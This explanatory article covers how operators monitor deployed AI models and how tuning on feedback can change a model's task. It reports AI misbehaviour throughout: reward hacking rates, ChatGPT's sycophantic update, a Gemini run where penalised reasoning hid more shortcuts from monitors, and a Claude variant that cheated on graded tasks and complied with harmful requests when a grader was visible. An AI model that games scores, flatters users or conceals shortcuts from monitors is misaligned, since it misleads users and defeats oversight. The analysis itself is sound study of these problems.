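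The signature estimates support his first point. His second doesn't refute the audit, because the sharp drop to 720 characters came while all the reasoning was still visible. Cherny acknowledged that drop and named two real changes. The release of Opus 4.6 on 9 February introduced *adaptive thinking*, a feature in which Claude sets how long it reasons. The default effort then went from high to medium on 3 March (4 March in Anthropic's later account). Only the first change came early enough to explain what happened in February.

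Vanik replied that he had seen the decline with effort set to maximum and adaptive thinking turned off. If those settings applied throughout and worked as intended, neither of Cherny's changes explains his results. It isn't clear that they did, because other users in the discussion disagreed about how the settings interact.

Cherny later commented on five transcripts that another user had submitted. Every request had asked for high effort, but Claude had done no reasoning on the turns where it made something up, such as a version number or a list of software packages. The turns with long reasoning were correct. He suspected that adaptive thinking was allotting too little reasoning to some turns, and recommended switching it off until his colleagues had investigated. One user reported a huge improvement after doing so, but the user who had supplied the transcripts soon posted new failures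 with the feature off.

This is more useful evidence than any of the averages because it compares good and bad turns within the same sessions. It also points towards inability, or at least carelessness, rather than misreading, since a model that invents a version number has correctly identified that the task calls for one. But five transcripts chosen by a dissatisfied user can't show how common the pattern was.

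In its late April postmortem, Anthropic confirmed that users had been right about the decline. Willison (2026), an independent developer, wrote that the complaints were "grounded in real problems". Anthropic also confirmed that less reasoning had hurt the product and that a bug had removed Claude's earlier reasoning. It did not confirm that hiding the reasoning did any harm, or that it adjusted reasoning to server load. Adaptive thinking is not among the three causes given in the postmortem.

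InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* says the symptoms in Laurenzo's complaint match the three causes closely, but the dates fit less well. The audit labels 8 to 23 March as degraded, while the bug that erased reasoning came on 26 March and the length limit on 16 April. Only the lower default effort could have contributed, and Vanik says he had overridden it. Reads per edit began falling in mid-February, before all three changes. The bug may help explain why interruptions rose from 5.9 to 11.4 per 1,000 tool calls between 24 March and 1 April, although one person's interruptions over nine days are weak evidence.

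The audit probably detected a real change, but it didn't identify the cause. Vanik had far more detailed logs than most customers, yet he still couldn't tell whether the model, the harness or his own work had changed. Anthropic could check what it had released and when, but at first it couldn't reproduce the failures.

Whoever was right about the reasoning's length, the display change that hid it also stopped some developers from using it to supervise the model. One wrote that he stopped Claude when he saw it thinking in the wrong direction, and another had a program that interrupted his agents whenever the word "pragmatic" appeared. Visible reasoning isn't always a faithful account of how a model reaches its answer, but these users had found it informative enough to act on.

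### What operators say they monitor

Anthropic relied heavily on people to report problems, and interviews with other companies suggest that this is normal. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven group discussions with 37 practitioners from six organisations, mostly in banking, financial technology and online retail. The practitioners worked with machine-learning models in general, such as fraud detectors, but the problems are much the same for a ticket sorter.

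In six of the seven discussions, participants described output statistics as a main signal, such as the share of cases a model marks as positive. One team expected that share to stay near 5% and would treat a jump to 20% as a clear sign of a problem with either the model or the customers. In four discussions, teams also tracked outcomes such as purchases or prevented losses. These outcomes often arrived late, and a small change in sales was hard to attribute to a change in a model.

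Many teams relied on people to notice when a system's results were wrong. "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool", one participant said. That participant's team discovered after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data. Another participant described mistaken changes to the rules that turn a model's scores into actions. Such a change is technically valid and the system behaves normally, but the action is wrong. A misread task is hard for software to detect for much the same reason.

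More monitoring wasn't always better, because it produced many false alarms. One team reduced them by reacting only when two signals changed together, such as a rise in missing input values and a shift in predictions. This works for faults that damage the inputs, but it could miss a misreading that begins while the inputs are normal.

Teams often had the information to explain an alarm but hadn't connected the two. They stored every version of their settings but had no automatic check comparing the date of a change with the date of a shift in the predictions. At one company, the team spent two busy weeks investigating a problem caused by a changed setting. Anthropic made the same mistake on 29 August 2025, when complaints jumped on the day of a load-balancing change and nobody immediately linked the two. Marking every change on the chart of complaints is about the easiest improvement an operator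 can make.

For language-model agents, the best figures come from Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses, 86 of them about systems in regular or pilot use. Only 31 of those 86 answered the question about evaluation, and they could choose several methods:

| Method | Share of the 31 respondents |
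|---|---|
| People check outputs | 74% |
| A model judge | 52% |
| Fixed rules | 42% |

Even a random sample of 31 answers would only place the first figure between about 57% and 86%, and this sample came from the researchers' professional networks and from events for people who build agents, so it wasn't random. Pan and colleagues also write that 74% depend primarily on human evaluation, but the respondents said only that they used it, and many used other methods too. The people who check may be experts, operators or end users.

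Of the 20 teams interviewed, 15 had no benchmark, which Pan and colleagues define as a set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests instead. Without a benchmark, a team has no fixed set of tasks to rerun after an alarm. The other five teams had built their own, mostly from existing logs, test cases and support tickets. In regulated fields, this took months of collecting and labelling data.

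All the interviewed teams that used a model judge combined it with human review. Typically, the judge gave each response a confidence score, and experts reviewed the low-scoring responses and a random sample of the rest. The random sample matters most if the judge shares the model's misreading.

Some teams also kept old models running because a newer one had broken their workflows. Others had to wait a long time for real feedback. For an agent that handles insurance approvals, for example, it comes when the company loses money or a patient's approval is late. Most deployed agents work under close supervision, which limits the harm in the meantime. In 68% of the surveyed systems, the agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes.

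*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compares incidents in Microsoft's generative AI services with those in its other services from June 2020 to February 2024. People rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. The AI services also had more false alarms (11.0% compared with 3.8%), and their incidents took about 1.7 times as long to resolve. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so immature monitoring explains some of the difference, and newer services may do better.

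Among the serious incidents that Chen and colleagues read in detail, 14.5% involved invalid output from a model, and users often reported these. The others were performance problems and failed deployments, which standard monitors are built to detect. Engineers under time pressure preferred quick remedies. Code bugs caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, but only 7.6% of the fixes changed code. Rolling back to an earlier version is sensible when customers are waiting, but it can end an incident before anyone has established whether the model was misreading its task.

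### Incidents nobody noticed

All this evidence concerns faults that somebody found. The Microsoft figures are shares of recorded incidents, and nobody can tell from the records how many incidents went unnoticed. Suppose a company has 1,000 recorded incidents, of which monitors detected 617 and people 383. If there were no others, the monitors caught 62% of all incidents. If another 1,000 went unnoticed, the monitors caught 31%.

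The same problem affects estimates of how long it takes to notice a fault. Anthropic's faults lasted between four days and about a month, but an average of such figures leaves out every fault that is still running. It is especially likely to omit a misreading that was there from the first day, because users complain when a product gets worse, and they would have seen no change.

An operator can miss a fault even while looking for one. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the team had found no single large problem, and attributed the complaints to shifts in behaviour over time and several smaller issues. According to *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside user, johnzfitch, the investigation missed another bug in a release from 1 October. By this account, the bug went unreported for 99 days,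 until the user reported it on 8 January 2026 with a way to reproduce it, even though OpenAI had been looking for this kind of fault during that time.

Published cases also come largely from programmers, who are unusual users because they quickly see when code doesn't work, know how to describe the failure, and discuss it in public. An internet provider's customers do none of this, and the provider has little reason to publish an account of tickets it sorted wrongly. Companies' published accounts are often brief. OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a status notice from 27 October, began by listing three affected services and saying the company was investigating a potential issue. An operator can use the notice's date to decide which outputs to recheck, but can't learn from the notice what the model was doing wrong.

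Most unnoticed incidents probably happen in automated pipelines. InfoQ quotes a user who found that Claude Code passes work to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than people expect, and that only the detailed logs show this. In a conversation, a person can see poor work and correct it, but the user wrote of such drops in quality that "in automated pipelines they're silent until 3 tasks downstream". By then, the error appears in a later step, so an investigator may start with the wrong model.

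An operator can roughly estimate how many faults go unnoticed by planting some and counting how many its monitors and staff find. Anthropic did something similar after the second incident, when it gave its automatic code reviewer the changes that had introduced the caching bug. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. This tested only one fault, which Anthropic already knew about. To estimate a detection rate, the internet provider would need to plant perhaps 20 different faults over several months, without telling the people who watch the dashboard.

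## When feedback changes how the model reads its task

Companies also use complaints, ratings and test scores to tune a model. These measures then influence which rule the model follows, and they can keep improving while the model's work gets worse.

### How tuning spoils a signal

Suppose again that 30% of upset customers complain if they have to wait, but only 10% of calm ones do. The internet provider tunes its ticket sorter by trying small changes and keeping those that reduce complaints.

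At first this helps. The sorter has been missing 50 outages a day that calm customers mention late in a long ticket, and 5 of those customers complain. A change to the prompt fixes this, and now every label is right. But 120 upset customers with working connections still have to wait, as they should, and 36 of them complain. The only change to the labels that lowers this number is to move upset customers up the queue:

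| State of the sorter | Wrong labels a day | Complaints a day |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 50 | 41 |
| Finds the missed outages | 0 | 36 |
| Goes by tone on half of the tickets | 120 | 24 |
| Goes by tone on every ticket | 240 | 12 |

(The 680 calm customers with working connections wait in every case, so the table leaves out their complaints.)

While the sorter is missing outages, fewer complaints mean fewer mistakes. Once it stops missing them, every 10 complaints the provider avoids come with 100 wrong labels. Nobody told the sorter to go by tone, and this can happen even if it has no information about complaints. The provider kept whichever version drew fewer complaints, so preventing complaints in effect became the sorter's task.

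A model is *reward hacking* when it raises its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. The security startup Gray Swan, quoted in TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, attributes this to training that rewards a model for passing a check. In Gray Swan's 25 test scenarios, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other current models cheated in more than 10%.

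### The ChatGPT update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains such updates. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of answer more likely. This update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

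The choice was reasonable, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and a new reward also reduces the influence of the existing ones. Some invented numbers show how this can tip the balance. Say an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.6 on thumbs ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings have a weight of *λ* and the main reward has the rest, the totals are

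*honest = 0.8 − 0.2λ*

*flattering = 0.6 + 0.3λ*

The flattering answer scores higher than the honest one once the weight *λ* exceeds 0.4, so a trial with a smaller weight could look harmless.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. It also ran an A/B test, and the small number of users who got the new model seemed to like it. This was weaker evidence than it appeared because OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage, and the company had just trained the model to earn better thumbs ratings. The internet provider would make the same mistake if it judged its tuned sorter by the number of complaints.

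Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their impressions were vague, and they didn't explicitly mention sycophancy, but nobody had tuned the model to please them. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later said this was the wrong call.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use, including user feedback, that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. User feedback helped reveal the problem, but it had also contributed to it. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. A thumbs-up right after an answer shows that the user liked it, but the user may not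 find out for weeks whether the advice was good.

This case fits the definition of a misreading fairly well. OpenAI's written principles for its models discourage sycophancy, and the previous version had been more balanced, so the problem was probably not a lack of ability. It is less certain how much of the change came from the thumbs ratings. The same update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI thinks they may have combined to cause the problem. It didn't publish a comparison with a version that lacked only the new reward.

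### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Penalties can spoil a signal too. Google monitors its models' written reasoning because a model that takes a shortcut often mentions it there. In October 2026, Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had accidentally reached this reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

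| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Terms related to shortcuts in the reasoning | down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with shortcuts | up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A dashboard that counted the suspicious terms would have shown a large improvement, although the model was apparently taking more shortcuts. In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

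The reasoning was still worth reading. If the features in the second row rise in proportion to the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while those it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. By the end, a person who read the reasoning behind each suspicious solution would still have found the shortcut mentioned in nearly two thirds of cases. Counting terms was a much worse guide than reading, probably because the model came to discuss its shortcuts in fewer or less obvious words.

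*Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* sorts rewards by whether they conflict with the reasoning a task requires. In one test, a model had to keep track of coin flips while a penalty discouraged long reasoning. The model began to use abbreviations so ambiguous that a reader could no longer tell what it was working out. Rewards that didn't conflict in this way left the reasoning readable.

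An operator who only rents a model can cause the same problem with a prompt. Some developers treated phrases such as "simplest fix" as a warning that Claude was about to do poor work. If they had told it never to write "simplest fix", the phrase would have disappeared from the logs, but the poor work might well have continued.

### A small model that learns every night

The longest experiment on this kind of loop is by Kongsilp (2026), in *Learning through Discernment*. A small model, Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters, worked through 30 tasks a day in a simulated web shop. Each night, the system trained the model on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Every morning, the model took an exam of 50 shopping tasks that were never part of its training, scored from 0 to 100. It started at about 13. The runs differed mainly in who chose the lessons:

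| Who chose the lessons | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own record of the outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model itself | 55 | 27 |
| The model itself, after seeing the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

When the model chose its own lessons, it improved for about a week and then lost most of the gain. Five more year-long runs with the third kind of judge ended with an average score of 5, while a year-long run with the true outcomes ended at 61.

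Kongsilp then trained a separate judge model that read only the user's request and reaction. The judge never changed during a run, so the shopping model couldn't influence its standards. But it scored politeness as approval. One simulated user asked for loafers, got nothing, thanked the assistant warmly for trying, and left. The judge gave this the top score with 92% confidence. Three of the five runs with this judge fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night, when each had trained on one to three such failures.

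The models in those runs seem to have learned to misread the task. Most of the skill in this shop is in finishing a purchase. The untrained model bought something in 19% of exam tasks, and models trained on true outcomes did so in 99%. Models that collapsed bought something in only 4%, as if the job were to look around and then end the conversation. With a model this small, however, the training may instead have damaged its ability to finish a task.

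An improved judge first decided whether the user had given a clear verdict. It accepted 1.0% of polite complaints and give-ups as successes, compared with 15.8% for its predecessor. Four of its five runs still fell from between 53 and 60 on day 14 to between 9 and 22 by day 60. Hardly any of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons don't explain the decline. These runs had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 for the runs that used true outcomes, but Kongsilp leaves open whether this shortage caused the decline.

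Across 97 two-week runs, those with a larger share of failures among their lessons did much worse (rank correlation −0.81). This correlation is partly circular, because a collapsed model produces only failures to learn from. The first night is a fairer test, since all the runs started at about the same level. Of the 20 runs whose judge read users' reactions, seven learned from a failure that night, and six of those ended at 3 or below.

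### When users can't see the result

Even a model that reads users' reactions perfectly can't learn from them what the users don't know. Kongsilp also tested the model in simulated customer service, where customers see the conversation but not the company's database. They sincerely thanked the model for changes it had never made or had made wrongly. As a result, 80% of the accepted lessons were failures. A larger version of the model, with 1.7 billion parameters, went from completing 23% of exam tasks to completing 4%.

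The internet provider has a similar blind spot, because on-call engineers see only the urgent queue. Suppose the sorter goes by tone and makes its 240 mistakes, and the provider tunes it on the day's labels after the engineers have corrected what they saw:

| Customers | Sorter's label | Label after corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 80 upset, no service | urgent | urgent |
| 120 upset, service works | urgent | normal |
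| 120 calm, no service | normal | normal |
| 680 calm, service works | normal | normal |

The corrected labels fit the rule that a ticket is urgent only if the customer has lost service *and* sounds upset, which isn't the intended rule. If the sorter learns this rule, a dashboard of the engineers' corrections will fall from 120 a day to zero, but the 120 calm customers without service will still be waiting. Tuning will have halved the mistakes, but the engineers won't see the ones that remain.

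### Outputs and notes that return as context

A feedback loop can also run through a model's context, without training. For example, investment agents with another model's transcript in their context continued the drift in that transcript.

Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, had GPT-3.5 play both the author and the judge of college application essays. The judge graded an essay from 1 to 10 using a rubric and suggested improvements, and the author then rewrote it. This cycle ran five times for each of 23 essays. People graded the same essays with the same rubric, and each person saw only one version of any essay. The judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which fell in the last round. Both sets of scores improved steadily only for grammar and punctuation.

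The conversation apparently caused the gap, rather than the judge's general standards. When the same model graded each essay without seeing the earlier exchange, its scores stayed close to the human ones. An operator can run this check, a fresh re-query applied to a judge, with one extra call per output. The gap was also statistically insignificant when author and judge saw different numbers of earlier rounds, even though one of them had more text to read. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads author and judge to misinterpret the rubric in the same way. GPT-4 showed a smaller gap, and the human scores for its essays rose again in the later rounds. Both models are old, so the size of the effect today is unknown, but keeping a judge out of the conversation it grades is an easy precaution.

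Many agents also keep notes for themselves, which they reread before each task. If a model rewrites all of its notes after every task, it can condense them so much that it performs worse. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) calls this *context collapse*. In a test with everyday apps such as email, the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens by step 60, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step, the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, which was lower than the 63.7% it had reached without any notes.

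This is one striking case rather than a measured rate. It is one of the few faults that a simple check on length would detect immediately, because the notes became 99% shorter in a single step. A gradual loss would be harder to detect. Suppose the ticket sorter's notes contain the line "slow connections count as urgent for hospitals", and a rewrite turns this into "give priority to important customers". The notes are barely shorter, but the sorter now has a different rule. Zhang and colleagues describe a related tendency in tools that improve prompts automatically. These tools often drift towards short, generic instructions and keep the faults of the prompts they started from.

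### When feedback loops improve the work

The same paper shows that notes can help a great deal if the software protects them. In its system, ACE, the notes are a list of separate items, each with counters for how often it helped or did harm. One copy of the model does the tasks, a second draws lessons from the results, and a third writes the lessons up as new items. An ordinary program then merges these into the list, so no model can erase the whole list by rewriting it. ACE beat strong alternative methods by an average of 10.6% on agent tasks and 8.6% on financial ones.

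ACE raised accuracy on the app tasks by up to 17.1% without being given any correct answers. It used *execution feedback*, the results of running the agent's code. An error message doesn't depend on the model's assessment of its own work. But code can run without errors and still do the wrong thing, as when a sorter labels every ticket "normal".

Results from Kongsilp's web shop suggest that the quality of lessons can matter more than their number, at least for a while. In one set of runs, users reacted plainly to the outcome, and a judge that read their reactions accepted at most seven lessons in two weeks. Four of the five models still finished with scores between 34 and 59, up from 13 at the start.

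Feedback based on true outcomes doesn't always prevent a decline. In the customer-service runs, the larger model's overall score also fell when it learned only from verified successes, from 23% to 13%. About three quarters of those successes came from airline tasks, which the model found easiest. Its airline score rose from 28% to 35%, so an operator who tested only those tasks would have seen an improvement. Its score on telephone support, which it never practised, fell from 32% to 10%. There were only three runs, and changes of less than about 10 points are within the noise, so the loss in telephone support is the clearer result.

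### Keeping some signals out of tuning

The usual remedy is to tune the model on some signals and cases and use the others only to check how it is doing. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, Zvi Mowshowitz makes this a strict rule that developers should never train on the method they use to detect misbehaviour. Google follows a version of this rule. According to its report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal.

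For the ticket sorter, the held-out evidence could be a weekly random sample of tickets that staff label without seeing the sorter's answers. In the first example, complaints fell by a third after tuning had made the sorter go by tone on half of the tickets, but a random sample of 100 tickets would have contained about 12 mistakes. The provider could also set aside repair records, which arrive days later but show who had no connection. When the signal used for tuning improves and the held-out one gets worse, the provider should suspect that tuning has changed the sorter's rule.

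The main drawback is that the provider can't use its best data to improve the sorter. By the earlier calculation, detecting a 2-point drop takes about 820 checked tickets. Staff have to label them all, but the provider can't use any of them as prompt examples or training data.

Held-out cases also become less reliable as a measure of accuracy with repeated use, even if no ticket from the set ever enters the prompt. Suppose the provider writes 20 versions of the prompt, each of which would get 90% of discriminating tickets right, and picks the one that scores best on its 40 held-out tickets. If the versions make their mistakes independently, the winner has an 81% chance of getting at least 39 right. That score suggests an accuracy of at least 97%, but the winner will get 90% of new tickets right, like the other versions. Choosing between prompts is a form of tuning, so the provider needs one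 set of tickets for making the choice and another for measuring the result. Whenever it changes the prompt because of a mistake in the second set, it should move that ticket to the first set and write a replacement for the second.

The rule also means that Google can't simply penalise a model when its monitor finds a shortcut in the model's reasoning. Instead, the company uses what the monitors find to help fix the training tasks that allow shortcuts. This is slower, and it may not remove the pressure completely. Google is less likely to fix tasks where the model takes a shortcut without mentioning it, so training can keep rewarding those shortcuts. Mowshowitz thinks that such measures have so far not seriously weakened the monitoring of reasoning, though he lists indirect pressure as one possible reason why monitoring is getting harder.

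Using human judgment as a held-out check can also delay good updates. OpenAI has committed to blocking a release based on qualitative signals even when A/B tests look good. If testers report that one update in five feels slightly off and most of those updates are fine, the company will delay several good ones for every bad one it stops. The company has also added sycophancy tests to its release process, but they will remain informative only as long as OpenAI doesn't train its models to pass them.

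Finally, held-out cases should look like ordinary work. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the most gameable tasks it could find. The model cheated on graded tasks but, like the normal version, refused harmful requests from ordinary users. It agreed to such requests when the prompt said it would be graded and its surroundings included a visible grader. A sorter tuned on a flawed score might likewise follow one rule on a file called "evaluation tickets" and another on the live queue. The provider can avoid this by putting the test tickets into the day's queue in the same format as the rest and removing their labels before they reach an engineer.
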